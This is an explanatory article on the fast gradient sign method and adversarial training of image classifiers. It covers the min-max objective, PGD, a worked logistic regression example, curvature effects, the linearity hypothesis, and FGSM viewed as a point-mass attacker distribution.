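# The fast gradient sign method as adversarial training: the point-mass attacker it assumes and where it fails

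## What is an adversarial attack, and what does training against one try to achieve?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. In a typical example from *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of MIT lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), an image classifier labels a photograph of a pig as an airliner after someone adds noise too faint for a person to notice. The problem is older than deep learning. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, cites work from 2004 on fooling spam filters. According to NIST, two groups independently discovered in 2013 that gradients give an effective way to build such inputs for neural networks.

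In adversarial training, the developer generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model to label them correctly. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, still calls this the most reliable known defence. NIST lists it among three classes of defence that have remained effective, though they usually lose some accuracy on unaltered inputs. Adversarial training is slow because every batch of training data needs a new attack. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduces that attack to a single step.

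### A classifier and its two gradients

A classifier takes an input $x$ (for an image, the list of its pixel values) and returns a probability for each possible label. Training adjusts the classifier's parameters $\theta$, the numbers that determine how it maps inputs to probabilities. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly the classifier does on $x$ when the right label is $y$. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to $y$. This loss is about 0.01 when the classifier gives the right label a probability of 99%, 0.69 at 50%, and 4.6 at 1%.

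Ordinary training lowers the loss by changing the parameters $\theta$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ gives the rate at which the loss rises as each parameter increases, and the training algorithm moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker keeps $\theta$ fixed and changes the input $x$ to raise the loss, using the gradient $\nabla_x L$, which gives the corresponding rate for each pixel value.

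Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients in neural networks, yields both the input gradient and the parameter gradient, but the two differ greatly in size. CIFAR-10, a benchmark used in much of this research, consists of colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so its input gradient has 3,072 entries. Goodwin, Brown and Helus (2020), in *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations*, trained a CIFAR-10 network whose parameter gradient has roughly 23 million entries.

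### What the attacker may change, and what the attacker knows

An attacker with no limits could swap the pig for a real photograph of an airliner, and the classifier would be right to change its answer. So the defender has to set a limit first. The most common limit uses the $\ell_\infty$ norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$, the largest absolute value of any entry in the perturbation $\delta$. The attacker may choose any $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is called the perturbation budget.

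The usual budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a value of 100 can change to anything from 92 to 108. All 3,072 values can change at once, in either direction, because the budget limits the change to each value, not the total change. Goodfellow and colleagues needed a smaller budget on larger photographs. An $\varepsilon$ no bigger than the smallest step in the 8-bit encoding was enough to change the label that GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, gave to a picture.

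The budget is a rough proxy for "looks the same to a person". Tilting a photograph by a few degrees leaves its content alone but changes many pixel values by far more than 8, so an $\ell_\infty$ budget rules out a change that any viewer would accept. If the budget is too large, the task becomes impossible. An attacker who may move each pixel by more than half its range can turn every image the same uniform grey, and no classifier could then tell them apart.

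The budget is one part of a threat model, which is a description of what the attacker may change, what they know and what they want. NIST classifies attacks by the attacker's knowledge: a white-box attacker knows everything about the model, while a black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box attacks lie in between. The distinction matters here because a white-box attacker can compute $\nabla_x L$ exactly.

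Few real attackers have full knowledge of the model they attack. Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks*, call assuming such knowledge unrealistic in security settings, where adversaries hide what they can from each other. NIST describes a commercial phishing-page detector whose image classifier had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images, without using gradients. The case for studying white-box attacks anyway is that they test a model against the worst an attacker could do.

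Keeping the model secret also protects it less than one might expect. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute model, uses its gradients to compute adversarial examples, and submits them to the target. This often works because models with different architectures or training data tend to misclassify the same adversarial examples.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. The figure means little unless the attack and the perturbation budget are reported with it. An attack can miss adversarial examples that exist, so measured robust accuracy can only overstate the model's accuracy against the worst allowed perturbation. AutoAttack, introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), is a standard set of four attacks run with fixed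 settings to measure robust accuracy. Three of them use the model's gradients, and the fourth only queries the model. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models, they got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but two cases, and the drop was more than 10% for 13 models.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss over the data. This objective does not cover inputs that are close to the data but would not occur naturally, so Mądry and colleagues argue in their lecture notes that adversarial examples should not be surprising. Training a model to be robust requires including robustness in the objective.

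Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote down the version that the field has used since:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\,\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The attacker's problem, usually called inner maximisation, is to find the allowed perturbation that gives the highest loss for one image $x$ with label $y$, with $\theta$ held fixed. The expectation $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}$ averages these worst-case losses over the data. The defender's problem, the outer one, is to choose $\theta$ so that this average is as low as possible.

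This objective is appealing because it does not refer to any particular attack. If the inner maximum is small for some image, the loss is small for every perturbation within the budget, however an attacker searches for one. But this holds only for the true maximum, which nobody can compute for a large network because the loss has many separate peaks as a function of the input. In practice, the training loop runs some attack and uses the perturbation it finds. Suppose the worst perturbation of an image has a loss of 3, but the attack finds one with a loss of 1. The update to $\theta$ then targets the perturbation the attack found, and may leave the loss on the worst one at 3. The robustness gained from training therefore depends on how good the attack inside the loop is.

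The outer problem turns out to be more manageable. A result from optimisation theory, Danskin's theorem, implies that under suitable conditions the gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to $\theta$ is just the ordinary gradient evaluated at the worst-case input. So the defender can find the perturbation $\delta^*$, treat $x+\delta^*$ as if it were a normal training image, and update:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y)$$

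where $\eta$ is a small step size. Then comes the next batch, with new perturbations computed against the new $\theta$. Strictly speaking the theorem does not apply here, since it needs a smooth loss and an exact maximiser and neural networks supply neither. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on experiment instead: in their runs the loss on attacked inputs fell steadily.

### Projected gradient descent

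For the inner problem they used projected gradient descent (PGD). Starting from $x^0$, which is either the original image or a random point within the budget, the attack repeats

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $\mathrm{sign}$ replaces each entry of the gradient with $+1$, $-1$ or $0$, so every pixel value with a nonzero gradient moves by the same small amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. The attack therefore performs gradient ascent, despite the word "descent" in its name. The projection $\Pi$ returns the result to the nearest allowed point. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, this means clipping each pixel value to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value.

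The CIFAR-10 networks of Mądry and colleagues were trained against an attack that takes seven steps of size 2 and can change each pixel value by at most 8 in total, both on the 0–255 scale. A pixel value that starts at 100 and whose gradient stays positive goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108. The fifth step would bring it to 110, and the projection puts it back to 108. If the gradient then turns negative because the other pixels have moved, the value goes down to 106. The extra steps let the attack respond when the gradient changes. FGSM computes the gradient only once, at the original image, and uses it to move every pixel the full $\varepsilon$.

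PGD can also stop at a peak in the loss that is not the highest. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final perturbations were far apart, but their losses were similar, with no outliers. This is decent evidence that gradient-based search seldom misses a perturbation with much higher loss. As they acknowledge, it doesn't rule out an isolated peak that such a search would never reach.

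### The attacker as a probability distribution

The min-max objective assigns each image one worst perturbation. A defender who is unsure what the attacker will do can instead describe the attacker by a conditional distribution $p(x'|x)$, the probability that an attacker who starts from input $x$ submits input $x'$. Gallego and colleagues build their defence on this description. In their fraud detection example, an honest customer changes nothing, so $x'$ equals $x$ with certainty. A fraudster alters the record, and the defender spreads probability over several possible alterations because they do not know exactly what the fraudster wants or what the fraudster believes about the classifier.

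The expected loss under $p(x'|x)$ is the average of the loss over the inputs the attacker might submit, each weighted by its probability. Suppose the attacker uses only two altered versions of an image, A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. If the classifier's loss is 0.2 on A and 2.0 on B, the expected loss is $0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 2.0 = 0.74$. To train against this attacker, the defender draws A or B at random with those probabilities each time the image comes up, and updates $\theta$ using the loss on that version.

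Now let the attacker submit B every time. The expected loss is 2.0, which is simply the loss at B, and there is nothing left to average. A distribution that puts all its probability on one point is a point mass. When the inputs vary continuously, its mathematical form is the Dirac delta, $\delta(x'-a)$, which is zero everywhere except at $x'=a$ and still has a total probability of one. (By an unlucky convention it shares its letter with the perturbation.) Its defining property is that averaging any function $f$ under it returns the value at that point:

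$$\int f(x')\,\delta(x'-a)\,dx' = f(a)$$

A weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, so no mixture of A and B gives the classifier a higher expected loss than B alone.

### What each step of the attack costs

Computing a gradient takes a forward pass through the network to get the loss and a backward pass to get the derivatives. Ordinary training needs one such pair of passes per batch. A $K$-step attack adds $K$ pairs, for a total of $K+1$, so training takes eight pairs per batch with a seven-step attack and two with a one-step attack. The steps must also run in sequence, because each gradient is computed at the point the previous step reached.

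Someone attacking a finished model pays this price once per input. A defender pays it for every image in every epoch, an epoch being one full pass through the training data. Goodwin and colleagues trained for 150 epochs on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, so a seven-step attack meant 52.5 million extra gradient computations, counted per image, where a one-step attack meant 7.5 million. On two graphics processors, training took 9.1 hours with seven steps, 2.9 hours with one step and 1.2 hours with no attack. (Their budget limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation, which hardly affects the count.)

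More recent measurements are similar. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, ran more than twenty methods on the same network with the same code. On CIFAR-10, FGSM training took 1,996 seconds and PGD training took 6,954. One-step training is three to four times faster on these figures. The "order of magnitude" often cited in this literature, including in Pan, compares multi-step adversarial training with ordinary training. The smaller saving still matters when a single run is long. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, put the earlier PGD training of a CIFAR-10 classifier at 80 hours, even though CIFAR-10 is a small dataset of small images.

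## How does the fast gradient sign method turn a gradient into a perturbation?

The inner maximisation is hard because the loss is a complicated function of the input. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the loss near $x$ with a linear approximation. A simple formula gives the best perturbation for that approximation, and FGSM uses the same perturbation on the real loss.

### From the gradient to the step

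Write $g$ for $\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$, the input gradient at the unaltered input. The first-order Taylor approximation of the loss is

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + g^\top\delta = L(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

The attacker's choice affects only the sum. Because an $\ell_\infty$ budget limits each $\delta_i$ separately, the attacker can maximise the sum term by term. If $g_i$ is positive, the best choice is $\delta_i = \varepsilon$. If $g_i$ is negative, the best choice is $\delta_i = -\varepsilon$. Either way the term contributes $\varepsilon|g_i|$. If $g_i$ is zero the choice makes no difference, and by convention the value stays where it is. This gives the FGSM formula:

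$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

The predicted rise in the loss is $\sum_i \varepsilon|g_i| = \varepsilon\|g\|_1$, where the $\ell_1$ norm $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $g$. A pixel value with a gradient of 0.001 moves as far as one with a gradient of 10. The $\ell_\infty$ budget limits each pixel value separately, so moving one doesn't reduce how far the others can move.

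If the constraint limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation, $\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon$, changing one pixel more leaves less room to change the others, so the attacker should make the largest changes where the gradient is largest. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that $g^\top\delta$ is at most $\varepsilon\|g\|_2$, and that the attacker reaches this value with $\delta = \varepsilon g/\|g\|_2$, a step along the gradient itself. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) derives a single formula for all $\ell_p$ norms, with FGSM as the case $p = \infty$.

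Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, measured how much distortion taking the sign adds. They used FGSM to attack a linear classifier of handwritten digits and got an error rate of 59.1%. They then scaled up the gradient itself and cut off each entry at $\pm\varepsilon$, which leaves pixels with tiny gradients almost unchanged. This second attack gave an error rate of 58.9% with a Euclidean distortion of 4.00%, compared with 4.57% for FGSM.

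Adding $\varepsilon$ to a pixel that is already white gives a value outside the valid range, so implementations clip the result to that range. The PyTorch tutorial *Adversarial Example Generation* (Inkawhich, 2018) clips to between 0 and 1. A black pixel that the step would darken therefore stays black. Clipping can make the gain smaller than $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$, but the clipped step is still the best valid one under the straight-line approximation, because the valid range, like the $\varepsilon$ limit, applies to each pixel separately.

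Inkawhich's model is a small network trained on MNIST, a dataset of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. Its accuracy was 98.7% on unaltered images, 90.6% at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 55.8% at 0.2 and 16.5% at 0.3.

### A worked example

Logistic regression, a linear classifier for two classes, is simple enough to work out the attack by hand. For an input $x$ with label $y = \pm 1$, the margin is $y(w^\top x + b)$, where $w$ is the weight vector and $b$ is a constant. The margin is positive when the classifier is right. The cross-entropy loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-\text{margin}})$. Its input gradient is $-y\,\sigma(-\text{margin})\,w$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, so it is always a multiple of $w$.

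Take $b = 0$, $y = +1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.25$, with these weights and inputs:

| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight $w$ | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Input $x$ | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Gradient $g$ | −0.71 | 0.35 | −0.18 |
| Step $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$ | −0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Perturbed input $x'$ | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

The margin at $x$ is $0.6 - 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6$, and the loss is 0.44. At $x'$ the margin is $0.1 - 0.45 + 0.075 = -0.275$, so the classifier gives the wrong label, and the loss rises to 0.84. All three entries of $x'$ are between 0 and 1, so clipping doesn't change them.

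A step of Euclidean length 0.25 along the gradient would lower the margin only to 0.03, so the classifier would still be right. The FGSM step is longer, though, with a Euclidean length of 0.43.

### Why the step is exact for logistic regression

The straight-line approximation predicts that the loss in this example rises by $\varepsilon\|g\|_1 = 0.31$, but it actually rises by 0.40. Even so, no other perturbation within the budget raises the loss more. The loss depends on the input only through the margin and always rises as the margin falls, so the attacker maximizes the loss by minimizing the margin. The margin is a linear function of the input, so the term-by-term argument applies to it exactly.

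Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* for every convex loss that never increases as the margin grows. So PGD gains nothing over FGSM on a linear model, since one FGSM step already reaches the maximum loss.

The exact solution also turns the min-max problem into an ordinary minimisation. The worst perturbation is $-\varepsilon y\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. Substituting it into the margin, with $y^2 = 1$ and $w^\top\mathrm{sign}(w) = \|w\|_1$, gives

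$$y\left(w^\top(x - \varepsilon y\,\mathrm{sign}(w)) + b\right) = y(w^\top x + b) - \varepsilon\|w\|_1$$

In the example $\|w\|_1 = 3.5$, so the margin falls by $0.25 \times 3.5 = 0.875$, as the calculation above found. With $\zeta(z) = \ln(1+e^z)$, FGSM training of logistic regression therefore minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\;\zeta\left(\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y(w^\top x + b)\right)$$

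(The version that Goodfellow and colleagues printed misplaces the label $y$, as Galloway and colleagues point out. Taken literally, it rewards large weights on examples with $y = -1$.)

The term $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ resembles an L1 penalty, which adds $\lambda\|w\|_1$ to the training loss to keep weights small. An L1 penalty pulls every nonzero weight toward zero with the same strength $\lambda$ throughout training. In the adversarial objective, the term is inside $\zeta$, so its pull on each weight is $\varepsilon\,\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the margin after the attack. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is 0.57 in the worked example, and it drops below 0.01 if training raises the attacked margin to 5. Goodfellow and colleagues saw this as an advantage, because an L1 penalty keeps shrinking the weights even when the attacked margin is already large.

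Whether the pull vanishes in practice depends on the budget. It did not vanish when Galloway and colleagues trained logistic regression to tell 3s from 7s with $\varepsilon = 0.25$. The attacked margins stayed low for much of training. In that range $\zeta(z)$ is close to $z$, so the adversarial objective behaves as if it included an ordinary L1 penalty. Goodfellow and colleagues had allowed for this when they warned that adversarial training makes underfitting worse.

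The FGSM-trained model classified about 96% of clean images and 71% of FGSM images correctly. Galloway and colleagues preferred an L2 penalty, which shrinks the weights. It reduced the FGSM error from 99% to 59%, still well above the FGSM-trained model's roughly 29%, and raised the clean error from 1.6% to 4%. In favor of the penalty, they argue that the FGSM-trained weights fit the digits badly and that setting a few well-chosen pixels to 1 reduced that model's accuracy to chance.

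Even with an exact attack, training the classifier can be slow, because $\|w\|_1$ has a kink wherever a weight is zero, which hampers gradient descent. In *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, Feng and Paudice (2026) proved that on data a linear classifier can separate even under attack, gradient descent with any constant step size turns $w$ towards the direction with the largest worst-case margin. They also proved that for any number of training steps, there is such a dataset on which the loss is still a fixed amount above its minimum.

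### When the loss curves

For a neural network the margin is not linear in the input, and the step is only as good as the approximation. The next term in the Taylor expansion shows what can go wrong:

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + g^\top\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\delta$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. Let $s = \mathrm{sign}(g)$. The FGSM step is $\delta = \varepsilon s$, so the loss changes by about

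$$\varepsilon\|g\|_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2\, s^\top H s$$

The linear gain is proportional to $\varepsilon$, and the curvature term is proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. The curvature term outweighs the linear gain once $\varepsilon$ exceeds $2\|g\|_1 / |s^\top H s|$, so the linear approximation fails at a smaller $\varepsilon$ where the gradient is small or the curvature is large.

Positive curvature along the step helps the attacker. *SOAR* (2020) gives the Hessian for logistic regression as $p(1-p)ww^\top$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of the label $+1$. In the worked example, adding the second-order term of 0.09 to the linear term of 0.31 gives 0.40, which matches the true rise to two decimals.

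Negative curvature can make the attack fail. Suppose the loss depends on one pixel, with a slope of 1 and a second derivative of −100. At $\varepsilon = 8/255$, or about 0.031, the linear gain is 0.031 and the curvature term is −0.049, so the FGSM step lowers the loss. A step of 0.01 would have reached the peak and raised the loss by 0.005. FGSM overshoots such peaks because it always takes the full step.

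The Hessian at $x$ can fail to reveal this danger. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network is linear within each of many small regions of input space. According to *Second Order Optimization for Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability* (2020), the cross-entropy loss of a ReLU network has no negative curvature at almost any point. An FGSM step overshoots because it crosses into regions with different slopes, and the second derivatives at $x$ contain no information about those slopes.

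Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, therefore measure the worst error of the straight-line approximation anywhere within the budget:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon, x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \left|L(\theta,x+\delta,y) - L(\theta,x,y) - g^\top\delta\right|$$

No allowed perturbation can change the loss by more than $\varepsilon\|g\|_1 + \gamma$, so a small gradient guarantees a small change only if $\gamma$ is small too. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, Qin and colleagues found $\gamma$ to be around 0.1 in networks trained against four or more attack steps and around 10 in networks trained against one or two. A loss of 10 is higher than that of a classifier that gives the right label a probability of 0.01%.

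The loss also curves enough to affect FGSM in networks without adversarial training. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 4/255. It kept 38.0% accuracy under FGSM and 0.2% under 20-step PGD. Harmful perturbations existed for nearly all the images, but FGSM's single step missed them on more than a third.

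### The training loop and the 2014 results

Goodfellow and colleagues did not train on perturbed inputs alone. Their objective mixes the loss on the clean input with the loss on the perturbed one:

$$\tilde L(\theta,x,y) = \alpha\,L(\theta,x,y) + (1-\alpha)\,L\left(\theta,\; x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)),\; y\right)$$

They used $\alpha = 0.5$ throughout, a first guess that worked well enough for them not to tune it. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the min-max objective with FGSM in place of the inner maximum. With clipping added, the loop is:

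```
for each epoch:
    for each batch (x, y):
        clean_loss = L(θ, x, y)
        g          = gradient of clean_loss with respect to x
        x_adv      = clip(x + ε * sign(g), 0, 1)
        adv_loss   = L(θ, x_adv, y)
        total      = α * clean_loss + (1 - α) * adv_loss
        θ          = θ - η * (gradient of total with respect to θ)
```

The last line treats `x_adv` as a fixed input. Differentiating through the attack would change little, because the sign function's derivative is zero almost everywhere. The attack also uses the true label $y$, which can lead to label leaking, where the perturbation itself reveals the label.

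The main experiments used MNIST with $\varepsilon = 0.25$, a quarter of the range from black to white. Goodfellow and colleagues justified this large perturbation by arguing that nearly all MNIST pixels are black or white and that people can still read the perturbed digits. They used a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions. Without adversarial training, it misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

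Adversarial training reduced that error to 17.9%. The network's average confidence on the examples it misclassified was still high, at 81.4%. Perturbations computed on the original network caused 19.6% error on the adversarially trained one, while transfer in the other direction caused 40.9%. All these figures come from single-step attacks, the kind used in training, so they are not evidence that the network resists stronger attacks.

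Much of the interest in adversarial training in 2014 was in accuracy on clean images. It reduced the error on the ordinary MNIST test set from 0.94% to 0.84%. Goodfellow and colleagues then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer and used the error on perturbed validation images to decide when to stop training. Five runs averaged an error of 0.782%, compared with 1.14% for the larger network without adversarial training, so the gain did not come from size alone. The result was the best then reported for methods that ignore the arrangement of the pixels, though it was not statistically different from an earlier 0.79%.

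They compared this with two simpler treatments. An L1 penalty on the first layer, with a coefficient of only 0.0025, left the network stuck at over 5% error on its training data, and smaller coefficients brought no benefit. They also trained networks on images with random noise of the same maximum size added. A network trained with every pixel randomly shifted up or down by exactly $\varepsilon$ still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples. Another, trained with noise drawn uniformly from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$, misclassified 90.4%, no better than a network with no defence.

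"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" attributes the failure of noise to random changes cancelling out. A small perturbation $\delta$ changes the loss by roughly $g^\top\delta$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. If $\delta$ is random with mean zero, that product is zero on average. Much of the noise therefore leaves the loss unchanged or even lowers it, and the network learns little from such examples.

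The gap between the effects of FGSM and random noise grows with the number of inputs. For a linear function of $n$ inputs whose weights all have magnitude $m$, FGSM changes the output by $\varepsilon m n$, whereas random changes of $\pm\varepsilon$ typically change it by about $\varepsilon m\sqrt{n}$. For a CIFAR-10 image with $n = 3{,}072$, $m = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 8/255$, those figures are 9.6 and 0.17. Training a network on random noise almost never exposes it to a perturbation like FGSM's.

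### The linearity hypothesis

Goodfellow and colleagues used the growth of $\varepsilon m n$ with $n$ to explain why adversarial examples exist. They argued that deep networks are too linear, whereas earlier writers had suspected that they were too nonlinear, with errors scattered through input space in tiny pockets. Designers choose nearly linear components such as ReLU and maxout units because they are easy to train, and a nearly linear function of thousands of inputs can change a great deal when every input changes slightly.

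"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" supports its linearity hypothesis with evidence beyond the success of FGSM. As $\varepsilon$ varied along the FGSM direction for a test digit, the wrong answers filled long unbroken stretches, whereas the older view would predict scattered pockets. Under this hypothesis, adversarial examples transfer because different networks resemble the same linear classifier. When a simple linear classifier and the maxout network both got an example wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For a radial basis function network, whose units respond only near particular points, the corresponding agreement with the maxout network was 54.3%.

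Later work supports parts of this argument. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved that one step along the gradient can change the answer of a two-layer network with random weights. The step's length need only be about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the input's length, where $d$ is the number of inputs. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, compared the same images at several resolutions and found that adversarial examples became easier to build as the resolution rose. They leave open whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry or the design of the networks. The 2014 argument also assumes that the typical weight $m$ does not shrink as $n$ grows, which is not guaranteed.

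The linearity hypothesis does not easily explain the gap between FGSM and PGD. If networks were close to linear within the budget, PGD's extra steps would add little, but on ordinary networks they add a great deal. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) raise this objection in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues go further and argue that linearity protects a network. In their experiments, adversarial training made the loss much less curved. Penalising curvature directly, with no adversarial examples in training, raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 0.0% to 36.3% at a budget of 8/255, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training.

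The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the 2014 argument is about the slope of the loss and the later one is about its curvature. In the 2014 argument, many small gradient entries add up to a large $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$. But a linear loss can be steep enough for a single step to raise it a lot, or so flat that no allowed perturbation changes it much. The later results do count against the claim that linearity is the main cause of adversarial vulnerability.

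Salvatore and colleagues propose instead that a network assigns each class to a vastly larger set of images than people do, so every image lies close to every class. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suspect the cause is superposition, in which a network packs more features into a layer than the layer has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another. Both papers state that the field has not agreed on the cause.

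## In what sense does this training assume a single attack per input?

For a given network and a labelled image, the FGSM formula leaves nothing to chance: it returns one perturbed image, and the network trains on that. Gallego and colleagues put this in the language of probability. Adversarial training with FGSM, they write, corresponds to sampling from a Dirac delta centred at the FGSM update:

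$$p(x'|x) = \delta\left(x' - \left(x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x \log p(y|x,\theta)\right)\right)$$

The lead author's doctoral thesis, *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (Gallego Alcalá, 2021), also describes the perturbation in ordinary adversarial training as single, optimal and deterministic. An FGSM perturbation is single and deterministic, but whether it is optimal depends on the shape of the loss.

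### Putting the delta into the expected loss

The formula with the minus sign gives the same perturbation as the usual FGSM formula, which adds $\varepsilon$ times the sign of the loss gradient. The minus sign appears because this formula uses the gradient of the log-probability instead. Cross-entropy is $L = -\log p(y|x,\theta)$, so its gradient is the negative of the log-probability gradient. In the logistic regression example, the first entry has a loss gradient of −0.71 and a log-probability gradient of +0.71, and both formulas move that entry by −0.25.

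Write $x_F = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y))$ for the FGSM point. The expected loss against this attacker is

$$\int L(\theta, x', y)\,\delta(x' - x_F)\,dx' = L(\theta, x_F, y)$$

by the defining property of the delta. The right-hand side is the loss that FGSM training computes for one image. In the logistic regression example it was 0.84, and a defender who sampled from the attacker distribution a thousand times would get 0.84 each time.

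FGSM training is identical to training against a point mass at $x_F$ for every network and every $\theta$, however curved the loss is, because the identity doesn't depend on how harmful $x_F$ is. PGD started from the unaltered image is also a point mass, as is an attacker who tilts every photograph by five degrees. Even ordinary training is training against the point mass $\delta(x'-x)$. The delta means only that the attacker's response to a given image is deterministic.

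The notation $p(x'|x)$ omits the label $y$ and the parameters $\theta$, although the location of the mass depends on both. In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) make the dependence on the parameters explicit by writing $p(x'|x,\theta)$. They model each training label as if it came from an unobserved, attacked version of the input. The probability of the label is then the average of $p(y|x',\theta)$ over the attacker distribution. Adversarial training is the limiting case in which that distribution is a point mass and the defender uses a single value of $\theta$ instead of a distribution over parameters.

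They average probabilities, while the expected loss averages negative logarithms of probabilities. The two differ when the attacker chooses at random among several versions of an input. Suppose the attacker submits two versions of an image equally often, and the classifier gives the right label a probability of 90% on one and 10% on the other. The average probability is 50%, which corresponds to a loss of 0.69, but the average loss is 1.20. A point-mass attacker submits only one version, so the two approaches give the same training objective.

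### The attack moves when the parameters change

Training changes $\theta$, and the FGSM point depends on $\theta$. By the chain rule, the full derivative of the training loss has two parts, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through the Lens of Bi-Level Optimization*, separate:

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}L(\theta, x_F(\theta), y) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x_F, y) + \left(\frac{dx_F}{d\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_{x'} L(\theta, x_F, y)$$

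The term $\nabla_\theta L$ gives the effect of changing the parameters while the attacked image stays fixed. The remaining term gives the effect of the attacker's response to that change. For FGSM, the response term is zero almost everywhere, because a tiny change in $\theta$ changes the entries of the input gradient slightly but seldom flips a sign. A training loop that treats the attacked image as fixed data therefore uses the correct derivative at nearly every $\theta$.

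The FGSM perturbation changes in jumps as the model's parameters $\theta$ change. For a pixel value of 100, a budget of 8 and a gradient entry of +0.0001, FGSM changes the pixel to 108. If the next update turns the entry into −0.0001, FGSM changes the pixel to 92, and the derivative before the update doesn't predict this jump. Goodfellow and colleagues noted in 2014 that gradient descent on the FGSM objective therefore doesn't account for how the adversary will react to a change in the parameters. They also tried perturbations that vary smoothly with $\theta$, such as small rotations of the input and steps along the scaled gradient. Training could then account for the reaction, but the regularising effect was much weaker. They guessed that this was because these perturbations are easier to resist.

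Zhang and colleagues later got better results with a one-step attack that omits the sign, while keeping an approximate response term. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, their method reached 48.8% accuracy under 50-step PGD with ten restarts, against 45.5% for FGSM training with a random start. The response term probably doesn't account for all of this gain, because the method also uses a different attack and a preliminary gradient step, and an epoch took 61 seconds instead of 23.

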